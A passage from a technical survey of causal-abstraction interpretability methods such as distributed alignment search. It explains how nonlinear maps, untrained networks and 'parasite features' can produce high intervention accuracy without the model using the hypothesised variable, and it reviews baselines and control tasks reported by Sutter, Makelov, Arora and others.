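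High accuracy with such a map is hard to interpret because the map can do the computation itself. In the "L equals R" network, for example, there may be a layer after which the network uses only the final answer, but whose state still differs slightly across the four combinations of L and R. A flexible map can identify each combination from these differences and assign it the coordinates (L, R). After the swap, the map's inverse produces the state for the new combination, so the network gives the right answer every time, even though nothing after this layer uses L or R.

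Sutter and colleagues note that any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. In one of their experiments, a nonlinear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout a network's training, while a linear map's IIA roughly followed the network's accuracy.

The onion formula has much less freedom, since it must use the same vector for a token at every position and a scale that follows a fixed equation. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest a different restriction. They fit the curve to naturally occurring states before testing any intervention, so the map's shape cannot adapt to the counterfactual labels.

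A formula also makes predictions for positions outside its training data, while a map that stores a separate rule for every position makes none. Researchers could fit the onion or spiral edit on the first six positions of a sequence and test it on the seventh to ninth, but neither group reports this experiment.

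## Randomly initialised networks that appear to run the algorithm

In the original DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues also tested the method on untrained networks, where it should fail because they have not learned any algorithm. They froze networks with random weights, which performed the equality task at chance, and trained rotations on them as usual. They kept the input at 16 numbers and varied the number of neurons per layer. IIA stayed at 50% in small networks but rose above chance once the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

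They took this as evidence that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That is a fair reading of the results for small networks, but the results for large ones suggest that it can. Language models are more like the large networks, since their states have thousands of dimensions and many hypotheses concern a single yes/no variable.

### Why spare dimensions help

Each neuron in an untrained first layer computes a random function of the input. Weighted sums of 16 such functions can approximate few useful quantities, but with thousands of neurons, some weighted sum comes close to almost any function of the input, including one that is small when $w = x$ and large otherwise. A learned direction can then capture whether $w = x$ even though the network never learned to compute it.

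The swap must also produce the right answers, which is harder. The counterfactual label is "true" when L in the source equals R in the base. Suppose everything after the swap is linear. The score for "true" is then a sum $a_L + c_R$, where the first term depends only on the source and the second only on the base. Getting all four combinations right requires

$$a_1 + c_1 > 0, \quad a_0 + c_0 > 0, \quad a_1 + c_0 < 0, \quad a_0 + c_1 < 0$$

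The four conditions cannot all hold, because the first two make $a_0 + a_1 + c_0 + c_1$ positive and the last two make it negative. At most three can hold, so IIA cannot exceed 75% if the combinations are equally common. A rotation can exceed 75% only if nonlinear layers after the swap happen to combine the two parts in the right way.

A wider layer has more subspaces to try. Choosing a subspace with half the layer's dimensions involves 64 free parameters in a 16-neuron layer and 640,000 in a 1,600-neuron layer.

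### Any algorithm fits any network

A nonlinear alignment map does not depend on later layers to combine the parts, because it can do this itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues proved that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm fits every network perfectly. More exactly, for any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions, there are invertible maps, one per layer, under which every interchange intervention gives the counterfactual label. The assumptions are:

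- The set of possible inputs is countable. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of vectors of arbitrary real numbers.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one state from which the network gives that answer without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a coordinate of its own, in an order that matches the algorithm, with at least one coordinate per layer left over.
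- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, at least for the states of all tokens taken together. Two different inputs could produce the same state only if some weight had one exact value, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of taking that value. The third assumption can fail in principle, because a language model's output layer may be unable to rank certain tokens first.

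The proof builds a lookup table. Suppose there are only four inputs, the state has two dimensions, and the map sends the state for input 1 to (1, 1), the state for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Replacing the first coordinate of input 1, the base, with that of input 3, the source, gives (3, 1). No input has these coordinates, so we can let the map's inverse send them to any unused state. We choose one from which the network outputs the counterfactual label for this pair. Doing the same for all twelve pairs of different inputs gives an IIA of 100%.

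There are always enough states to choose from. If an answer scores clearly highest at one state, it also scores highest at all nearby states, so infinitely many states give each answer. Countably many inputs use only a negligible part of these states. For algorithms with several steps, the proof handles the layers in order and uses the spare coordinates to preserve what earlier layers held.

In this construction, the swapped coordinate holds the identity of the whole source input rather than the variable. The other coordinate holds the identity of the base input, and the answer comes from the table.

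Strictly, the theorem does not cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. But the construction needs the network to be correct only when a swap changes nothing, as when an input serves as its own source, because the network then gives its ordinary answer. If the base and source always differ, the same table gives an IIA of 100% even for a network that gets every input wrong.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not tell us where the network represents each variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) recounts a similar problem in philosophy. Putnam and Searle argued that simple accounts of what it means for a physical system to implement a computation are trivial, because they demand so little of the mapping between physical and computational states.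 Philosophers usually hoped that causal and counterfactual requirements would solve this. The theorem shows that requiring agreement under interchange interventions is not enough if any map is allowed.

### Reversible networks as alignment maps

The existence of a perfect map does not mean that gradient descent can find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues used reversible residual networks, or RevNets, as alignment maps. A RevNet layer splits its input into halves $x_1$ and $x_2$ and computes

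$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1)$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. We can undo the layer exactly by computing $x_2 = y_2 - G(y_1)$ and then $x_1 = y_1 - F(x_2)$, even though $F$ and $G$ themselves may not be invertible. With $\phi$ for the whole map and $S_k$ for the matrix that selects $k$ coordinates, the swap becomes

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b) + S_k\,(\phi(h_s) - \phi(h_b))\big)$$

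If $\phi$ is a rotation, this is standard DAS. The number of RevNet layers and the hidden size of $F$ and $G$ control how complex the map can be. Sutter and colleagues used ten layers with hidden size 16 for the main results on the equality task, and up to eight layers with hidden size 64 for language models. They measured all IIAs on held-out data and compared the RevNets with rotations and with swaps of plain neurons.

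In the trained equality network, the nonlinear maps reached nearly 100% for both relations and for the left relation at every layer, while linear scores fell in layer 3. The linear scores may fall there because few of the network's layers remain to combine the swapped part with the rest, which a RevNet can do itself. A researcher who used only rotations would conclude that the relations are in the early layers, a pattern that does not appear with RevNets.

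In untrained equality networks, the most complex maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in layer 1. These networks answer at chance, so even a perfect swap of a variable they used would score only about 50%. Most of the extra 30 points must therefore come from the map.

### Two algorithms in a network with a known answer

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that they had trained to use a particular algorithm. The task has six objects, which form three pairs. Write $p$, $q$ and $r$ for whether the first, second and third pairs match. The correct answer is

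$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) = q \wedge (p \vee r)$$

The left side suggests an algorithm that computes $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$ and checks whether either is true. The right side suggests one that computes $q$ and $p \vee r$ and checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but they predict different results for swaps.

In one experiment, the training objective forced the second layer of a 24-neuron network to hold $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$ in separate groups of 12 neurons. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored almost perfectly in that layer and the wrong one scored about 75%. In a second network, trained to hold $q$ and $p \vee r$, the correct algorithm scored almost perfectly and the wrong one about 65%. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both networks.

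The wrong algorithm should fail in the first network if the layer holds only what the network learned in training. When $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$ are both false, $q$ is undetermined, because the second pair might match while the others don't, or the reverse. A map can then recover $q$ only from other information about the objects in the layer. This experiment is especially convincing because we know the right answer in advance, and linear maps find it while nonlinear maps do not.

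### Untrained language models

The language-model experiments used indirect object identification, the same kind of name task Tanyel and Ayvaz used. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. If the giver is named first in the source, swapping its value from the source into this example should change the answer to "Kristi", whatever names the source contains. Scoring compares only the two names, so a swap that does nothing should score about 50%.

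Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They swapped half the dimensions of the hidden state at the middle layer and trained each map for two passes over a million interventions. Only the two larger models learn the task during training, but RevNet maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes.

The trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the states of such small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, making it harder for a map to extract the information it needs. If so, the score here depends on how easily the map can separate inputs rather than on whether the model has learned anything about givers and recipients.

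They also followed the 410M model through training. It began to learn the task at about step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA during training of Pythia-410M |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | close to 100% at every step, including before training |
| RevNet, 4 layers | similar, with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | reaches 100% only as training advances |
| Rotation | follows the model's own accuracy and approaches 100% at the end |

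At step 1,000, the model may be predicting tokens mostly from their overall frequency. Its output would then depend little on its hidden states and be hard to control through them.

When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other training runs of the 410M model, they could not find a good map for one of them, even after that model had been trained and had learned the task. They attribute this to their search for the map, which they had not tuned much. The theorem concerns which maps exist, not whether gradient descent finds them, so a low IIA with a nonlinear map may still reflect a failed search.

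### How the score depends on map size, swap size and layer

A single high IIA doesn't show whether the network or the map is performing the computation, but how IIA changes with the experimenter's choices gives some indication. In the trained equality network, one-layer RevNets scored higher as their hidden size grew and as more coordinates were swapped. If the network stored a yes/no variable cleanly in its state, a simple map and a small swap should already work. Continued improvement with larger maps suggests that the map is computing something, although the same curve would appear if the network did encode the variable but in a complicated way.

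Comparing IIA across training steps is more informative. In the equality network, complex maps had high IIA before training, while simpler maps improved gradually as the network learned. IIA that is already high at step 0 can't be evidence of a learned algorithm, but IIA that rises with the network's accuracy could be. Training also changes the states in many other ways, however, so the rise may have another cause.

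In untrained networks, good maps were easier to find in later layers, whereas linear swaps in the trained network work best in layer 1. Later layers are probably easier in untrained networks because less of the random network lies between the swap and the output, so gradient descent can control the answer more directly. If accuracy rises towards the output without training, cells at later layers in a sweep need a stricter baseline.

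The results differed for the third hypothesis, in which the network stores only the first object. In the trained network, its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, even though the theorem suggests that some map should succeed. Interventions had some success in layer 3 during the first half of training, but this faded later.

To find out why, Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on the training data. It did not exceed 0.55 with the usual 1.28 million training samples, but it was over 0.99 with only 1,000. The map was thus large enough to memorise the small training set but not the large one. If $F$ and $G$ each have a single hidden layer of 16 neurons, a ten-layer map of a 16-dimensional state has about 5,600 parameters, which is plenty for 1,000 yes/no answers but far too few for 1.28 million arbitrary ones.

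A hypothesis can still fail when tested with a nonlinear map of limited size trained on a lot of data. In the trained network, the two relations passed this test and the first object did not. In practice, the theorem's extreme case matters most when the training set is small compared with the map, as it is in many sweeps, including those with a few hundred pairs and thousands of dimensions.

### Testing on new names

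In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but used names that also appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410M model with separate sets of names for training and testing. Even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still reached 100% accuracy and linear maps scored reasonably high.

An untrained model fails roughly because it represents each name by a random vector, and its output layer has another random vector for each name. A map trained on sentences about Juana and Kristi can learn to detect those vectors and write back the right one, but this doesn't help with Andrew, whose vectors are unrelated to theirs. A trained model has learned to treat names alike, so a map can use a property such as "the name that occurred twice", even for names it wasn't trained on.

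This result supports the view that generalisation separates real alignments from fitted ones. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The map needs an entry for every pair of inputs. They also stress that the theorem guarantees nothing about inputs outside the training data.

In the equality task, however, testing on new inputs rules out a lookup table but not a map that has learned the task itself. The objects are random vectors, so practically every object in the test set is new, and maps on untrained networks still exceeded 80% accuracy. Whether two vectors are equal depends on the distance between them, and a small neural network can learn this as a general rule.

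Sutter and colleagues ran the new-name test only on the 410M model. Running it on the trained 31M and 70M models, which do not learn the task, would be useful. If a map worked on new names in those models too, success would depend on general features of trained states and would not require the model to use the variable.

### Control tasks and selectivity

An untrained network shows what a search can achieve when the network has learned nothing, and a control task shows what it can achieve in the trained network when the hypothesis is absurd. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks for probes, which they trained on arbitrary labels to measure how much a probe could memorise. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapted the idea to interventions. Its benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing "is" after "The author near the senators" and "are" after "The authors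 near the senators".

Each control task replaces the two correct continuations with "dog" and "give". In a pronoun task, for example, the correct continuation becomes "dog" wherever it was "he" and "give" wherever it was "she". No well-trained model uses gender to choose between "dog" and "give", so a successful swap must come from the search.

For each layer and each part of the sentence, Arora and colleagues trained a rank-1 swap on 400 pairs and tested it on 100 others. They measured the change in log odds:

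$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s \mid b, s)}{p'(y_b \mid b, s)}\right)$$

Here $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the correct continuations of the base and the source, $p$ is the model's probability without the swap, and $p'$ is its probability with the swap. Selectivity is this effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. The table shows the effect and the selectivity for DAS and for the direction of a linear probe, averaged over tasks and layers, using the best part of the sentence at each layer.

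| Pythia model | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

In the 1B model, a DAS swap typically multiplies the odds of the source's answer by about 46,000, compared with 39 for the probe. However, the probe has higher selectivity, which is the effect after subtracting the control. Selectivity can exceed the raw effect because a swap sometimes favours the wrong control word. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

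Their control changes the output words but keeps the division of the sentences into two classes, so the variable is real and the model may well represent it. The control therefore measures how easily DAS can attach a real variable to the wrong words. To measure how easily DAS can find a subspace for a made-up variable, we would need an arbitrary division. In the naming task, for instance, we could assign each name a random yes/no value and search for a subspace that carries it. That subspace could not generalise to new names, since nothing determines their values.

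Arora and colleagues also found that DAS had an effect in Pythia-1B at every stage of training, including right after initialisation. They report that Wu and colleagues had seen the same with a version of DAS, both on a randomly initialised model and with irrelevant output words. Running DAS on an untrained network is a more demanding check than the random rotation in the Alpaca experiment, which applies an untrained map to a trained network and so gives the score without a search. Only a full search on an untrained network shows how much the search can produce by itself.

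### Subtracting a random-network baseline

We can use the untrained score as a baseline, in the same way as the control task. For each cell in the sweep, we repeat the search on a network with the same architecture and fresh random weights, using the same map, rank, training pairs and number of seeds. We then subtract the untrained network's held-out IIA from the trained network's.

Suppose the trained network scores 95% at rank 512 and 90% at rank 16, while the untrained one scores 80% and 52%. The differences are 15 and 38 points, so the 90% score is better evidence that training produced something relevant. Because the untrained network's score varies with rank and layer, we have to subtract it separately for each combination before choosing the best one. Subtracting a single average would favour the combinations where the search is most flexible.

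Several details can make the baseline misleadingly low:

- The search needs as much training and tuning as on the real network. For the untrained 31M Pythia model, the loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. Training lasted about 7,800 steps, so stopping at 6,000 would have given a reassuring baseline and a wrong one.
- The pairs must be those that the trained network gets right, since filtering by the untrained network's answers would select a different and mostly arbitrary set.
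- The score should compare the same possible answers for both networks. An untrained language model that can output any token will almost never produce the right name without an intervention, so its floor is close to 0%, whereas a choice between two names puts it at 50%.

Testing several random networks is better than testing one, because more test pairs reduce the noise in a single network's score but don't measure how much scores vary between networks.

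The difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores does not measure how much of the trained network's score comes from running the algorithm. A search on a trained network may succeed through features that an untrained one lacks, whether or not the trained network uses them for the task. The difference can also be negative, as it would be for the small Pythia models that scored lower after training. When the untrained network scores 100%, we learn nothing about the trained network from the experiment, because its score cannot be higher.

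In that case, changing the experiment makes more sense than subtracting. We can shrink the map or make the test harder until the untrained network falls to its floor, and see whether the trained one still scores well. The test with new names did this for Pythia-410M. A control task on the trained network is also useful because it covers the features that appear only with training.

### No agreed price for complexity

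These controls don't settle how complex a map can be and still be credible. Rotations may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, as the small recurrent networks with onion codes do, but a sufficiently flexible map can find any algorithm in any network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

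Counting parameters does not justify treating linear maps as simpler than nonlinear ones. Pythia-410M has a 1,024-dimensional state, so a subspace with half its dimensions has about 262,000 free parameters. A one-layer RevNet with hidden size 64 has about 132,000 if $F$ and $G$ each have one hidden layer, so by this measure the nonlinear map is simpler. We could instead define rotations as always simpler, but that assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is part of what we want to test.

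Researchers had the same debate about probes. Besides control tasks, they proposed plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes, measuring how briefly a probe and its errors can be described, and finding directions without labels. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these settled the question. For instance, a plot of accuracy against complexity shows which maps are worth considering, but not which one matches the network.

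The training curves for Pythia give some intuitive support to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot formalise it. They also found linear maps whose IIA exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation may partly learn the task. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect a linear code. Even then, *Parasite Features* shows that a rotation can fit a feature that plays no part in the network's computation.

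## Swaps that succeed by joining unrelated directions

A rank-1 swap in a trained network can produce the predicted answers, including on new inputs, even if the swapped direction does not represent a variable the network uses. Combining a direction along which the inputs differ with another that changes the output is enough, and large networks have many of both.

### A gender coordinate that controls the verb

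Suppose a language model stores the number of a sentence's subject in one coordinate, with −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. Later layers produce "are" if this coordinate is positive and "is" otherwise. Another coordinate stores the subject's gender, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, but it has no outgoing weights, so later layers don't use it. Sutter and colleagues use a similar network as a thought experiment in *Parasite Features*.

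We test the hypothesis that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", which is false by construction. All the test sentences have singular subjects. With gender as the first coordinate, the state for "The man next to the counter" is (−1, −0.5) and the state for "The woman next to the counter" is (1, −0.5). The model continues both with "is".

Let the man be the base and the woman the source, so that the counterfactual label is "are". Swapping the gender coordinate gives (1, −0.5), and the model still writes "is". Swapping the number coordinate changes nothing, because it is −0.5 in both states. But we can also swap along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The states differ by (2, 0), which has component $\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so

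$$h' = (-1, -0.5) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 0.5)$$

The number coordinate is now positive, and the model outputs "are". Exchanging base and source gives (0, −1.5), and the model outputs "is", again as predicted.

On pairs with different genders, the best IIA is therefore 50% at rank 0, 100% at rank 1 and 50% at rank 2. "L equals R" gives the same curve, although in that case the swap moves a variable that the network uses.

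The diagonal works because a swap takes the difference between the two states along $v$, which here reflects gender, and then adds that multiple of $v$ to the base, which here changes number. Tanyel and Ayvaz use the same geometry to explain why DAS can move the output further than whole-state patching does. In this example, patching the whole state has no effect, so the swap's entire effect is in excess of it.

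### An idle layer in GPT-2

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) called this kind of success an interpretability illusion. In the paper's version, one direction distinguishes the inputs but is disconnected, meaning that no later computation uses it. The other is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but its value is nearly the same for all inputs in the task.

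They looked for such a pair in GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification, a task where the model has to name the recipient. The high-level variable is again whether the repeated name, the giver's, comes first or second. An earlier analysis of this model found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the last token, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to find the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but contributes almost nothing.

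This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, and an output matrix maps their values back to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS at rank 1 on the neurons and split the resulting direction into a part that the output matrix maps to zero and the remainder. They did the same in the residual stream after layer 8, splitting the direction into a part that three of the heads that copy the name read and a part that those three do not.

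The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds, that each swap removed. At 100%, no preference remains on average.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that is ignored | 0% | 0.0% |
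| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that is ignored | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, removing the ignored part of the direction eliminates most of the effect, even though that part has no effect by itself. In the residual stream, removing the ignored part barely changes the effect. The residual-stream direction is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78.

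Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, since the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. Evidently, a swap can succeed at this site without the MLP having learned anything about names. The researchers expect similar directions in most MLPs between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

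Alternatively, the MLP might contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, and the swap might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this less plausible because the swap can succeed even when the MLP's weights are random, and because it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components contributed to the task.

### Genuine directions overlap with ignored ones

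Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that a genuine representation can also have a large component that later layers ignore, because earlier layers determine how the states vary, and that variation can include directions that the next matrix ignores.

They show this with Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which takes a number $x$, stores it as $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third coordinate carries the number to the output. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along the spurious direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of 5, although the third coordinate has not changed.

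The genuine direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which makes up 80% of its squared length, and a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that using only the read part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a direction that everyone accepts as genuine.

This calculation uses the read part at its shortened length, but a swap needs a unit vector. Swapping along the rescaled vector (0, 0.89, 0.45) moves the output all the way to 5, so the genuine direction passes. The spurious direction also passes, because its read part differs only in length. In a network with a single output, the test can't distinguish the two. In GPT-2's MLP, the read part can point anywhere in 768 dimensions, so removing the ignored part can make a real difference.

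Their general point still holds, because overlap with ignored directions does not prove that a feature is spurious. But it does not explain the random-weights result, which is better evidence that the MLP direction gives no information about what GPT-2 learned.

Wu and colleagues also object to the measure because a swap can remove half of a preference without mattering much, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. GPT-2's preference was much stronger, however, at about 33 to 1 on average. Removing 47% of it in log odds leaves roughly 6 to 1, a large change for one component. Still, relying on IIA would not have misled a researcher in this case. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, IIA was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they treat the 4% as a failed search.

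Makelov and colleagues report a second example, in which swaps make GPT2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. This example is weaker evidence because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues say, such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer.

### Two active directions with no connection

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, where every update to a token's state has to pass. Sutter and colleagues found spurious features there as well. They define two kinds of direction for a yes/no variable:

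- A discriminative direction $\psi_D$ separates the inputs. The state's component along it is above $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ when the variable is true and below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$ when it is false.
- A steering direction $\psi_S$ controls the output. A component above $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ produces one answer, and a component below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$ produces the other.

A parasite feature joins a discriminative direction and a steering direction that are causally independent in the network. Unlike in Makelov and colleagues' illusion, later layers may use the discriminative direction for some other purpose, and the steering direction may be active on other inputs. The two directions also need not be perpendicular. The argument that the feature is spurious depends on the directions being unrelated, so Wu and colleagues' point about ignored directions does not rebut it.

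Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can produce such a feature under three conditions. A steering direction must exist, a discriminative direction must exist, and the inputs must be separated well enough. The last condition requires that the two directions are not parallel and that

$$2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}} > \varepsilon_{\text{spread}}\,(\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}})$$

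Here $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ is the largest size of any state's component along $\psi_S$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance between the size of such a component and the threshold $\delta_{\text{steer}}$. $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference along $\psi_D$ between two inputs with the same value of the variable.

We can see where the inequality comes from by writing out the swap. A rotation has to measure and write along the same vector, but a general linear map can use two:

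$$h' = h_b + \big(r^\top(h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r^\top w = 1$$

If $\psi_D$ and $\psi_S$ are perpendicular, the proof uses $r = \psi_D$ and $w = \psi_D + \lambda\psi_S$. The swap then moves the base along $\psi_S$ by $\lambda$ times the difference between the inputs along $\psi_D$. When the variable differs, this difference exceeds $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$, and the move must be large enough to carry any state past the opposite threshold. When the variable is the same, the difference is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$, and the move must be too small to cross a threshold. So we need

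$$2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}\,\lambda > \varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{spread}}\,\lambda < \varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$$

and the third condition guarantees that such a $\lambda$ exists.

Suppose the gender coordinate in the gender network is slightly noisy, with $\delta_{\text{disc}} = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}} = 0.2$. The number coordinate is always −0.5, so $\varepsilon_{\text{max}} = 0.5$. A steering threshold of 0.1 gives $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}} = 0.4$. Any $\lambda$ between 0.33 and 2 works.

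In the proof, an unchanged output counts as correct when base and source share the same value. This is right if the network already gives the algorithm's answer without intervention, but not for two feminine subjects in our example, where the algorithm predicts "are" and the model outputs "is". So for a task the model does not perform, the theorem covers only swaps between different values.

Sutter and colleagues proved a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify the difference between the inputs, so $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ must exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$, and the states for each value must lie close together. The gender network meets these conditions, so the plain diagonal worked.

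### Gender and verb number in trained models

To test whether this is possible in real models, Sutter and colleagues trained swaps on Pythia-1B that make a subject's gender control the number of the verb. The model handles both gender and number agreement well, and neither task requires connecting the two. All subjects were singular. They swapped at the last token of the subject, trained on 400 pairs and tested on 50 new ones. Some training pairs had subjects of the same gender, and for these the swap was supposed to leave the odds unchanged.

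They compared two kinds of alignment map, swapping a single coordinate in each. One was the usual rotation. The other rotated the state and then applied an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, so it could measure along one direction in a plane and write along another. They scored both by the change in log odds, a metric that Arora and colleagues introduced.

In Pythia-1B, rotations had some effect, but the maps with the extra linear step had a stronger effect across the layers, with a peak at layer 4. Two other models gave these values at selected layers:

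| Layer | GPT-2 medium, rotation | GPT-2 medium, with linear step | Qwen2-1.5B, rotation | Qwen2-1.5B, with linear step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | 2.46 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| 11 | 1.56 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 2.83 |
| 14 | 2.31 | 1.08 | 1.80 | 2.55 |
| 18 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 1.92 | 2.39 |
| 23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| 27 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A value of 2.83 means the swap multiplies the odds of the intended verb form by about 17. For comparison, random directions in Arora and colleagues' grammatical tasks had an average effect of at most 0.05 in any Pythia model.

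The linear step helps at 26 of Qwen's 28 layers. In GPT-2 medium, the plain rotation does better at most layers. Maps with the linear step include every rotation, so the search over them must have missed better solutions at those layers. More importantly, a rank-1 rotation in GPT-2 medium can multiply the odds by about 12 for a rule that there is no reason to expect the model to follow. Sutter and colleagues suggest that rotations may find parasite features in this model, but they do not settle the question.

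The effect is present in the earlier and middle layers and disappears by the last one, because the last layer's state at the subject token can no longer influence the next word. A real variable stored at that token would produce the same pattern, so the problem could not have been detected from the layer curves.

Testing on new words doesn't always expose such a swap either. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They trained a swap that made the topic, entertainment or food, control the answer. On nouns and adjectives not seen in training, the swap multiplied the odds of the intended answer over the other one by 37. The maps fitted to an untrained Pythia model had failed on new names, but a parasite feature can generalise because both of its directions do. This feature was imperfect,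 since swaps between two nouns on the same topic also shifted the odds.

### Plotting the output over the plane

The linear step acts on only two coordinates, so Sutter and colleagues could plot what happens everywhere in that plane. They went through a grid of points, moved a randomly chosen test prompt to each one, and let the model continue. At each point they recorded how far the output had shifted towards plural verbs:

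$$\Delta = \big(\log p'(\text{plural}) - \log p(\text{plural})\big) + \big(\log p(\text{singular}) - \log p'(\text{singular})\big)$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities before and after the move.

For gender and verb number at layer 4, the prompts form two clusters at opposite ends of one diagonal, in a region where the output does not change. The regions that favour singular and plural verbs lie towards the ends of the other diagonal. If the clusters are at, for example, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), replacing only the first coordinate of one with that of the other gives (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The output changes at these corners, which no prompt occupies.

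Sutter and colleagues made the same plot for genuine number agreement at layer 2, where the swap had an effect of 4.3. Singular and plural prompts lie inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so a swap moves a prompt to where other prompts already are.

The right angle in the first plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because an invertible linear map can make any two non-parallel directions perpendicular. The positions of the prompts are more informative. If both clusters of prompts lie where the output is the same, swapping both coordinates doesn't change the output, so a swap only has an effect if it separates two coordinates that normally change together.

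That pattern can also occur with real variables. In "L equals R", swapping both bits leaves the answer unchanged when both differ between base and source, even though the network uses each bit. We also can't rule out from the plot that two genuine features normally cancel. For gender and verb number we have independent grounds to reject this, but a researcher testing a plausible hypothesis would not have such grounds. The comparison with number agreement is also only one example from one layer, and it gives no rule for interpreting plots that fall in between.

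### Removing the plane

If the network needs a feature, deleting it should damage performance. Sutter and colleagues could not run this test on gender and verb number, because the model does not follow that rule. They ran it instead on their other main task, two-digit addition, where deleting the plane hardly affected accuracy.

Good performance after deletion suggests that the network does not need the feature, but other components may compensate. A drop in performance would also be ambiguous, because the steering direction for verb number may well take part in ordinary number agreement. Deleting a plane that contains it could then harm the model's grammar even if gender has nothing to do with verbs.

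### Whether the altered states occur naturally

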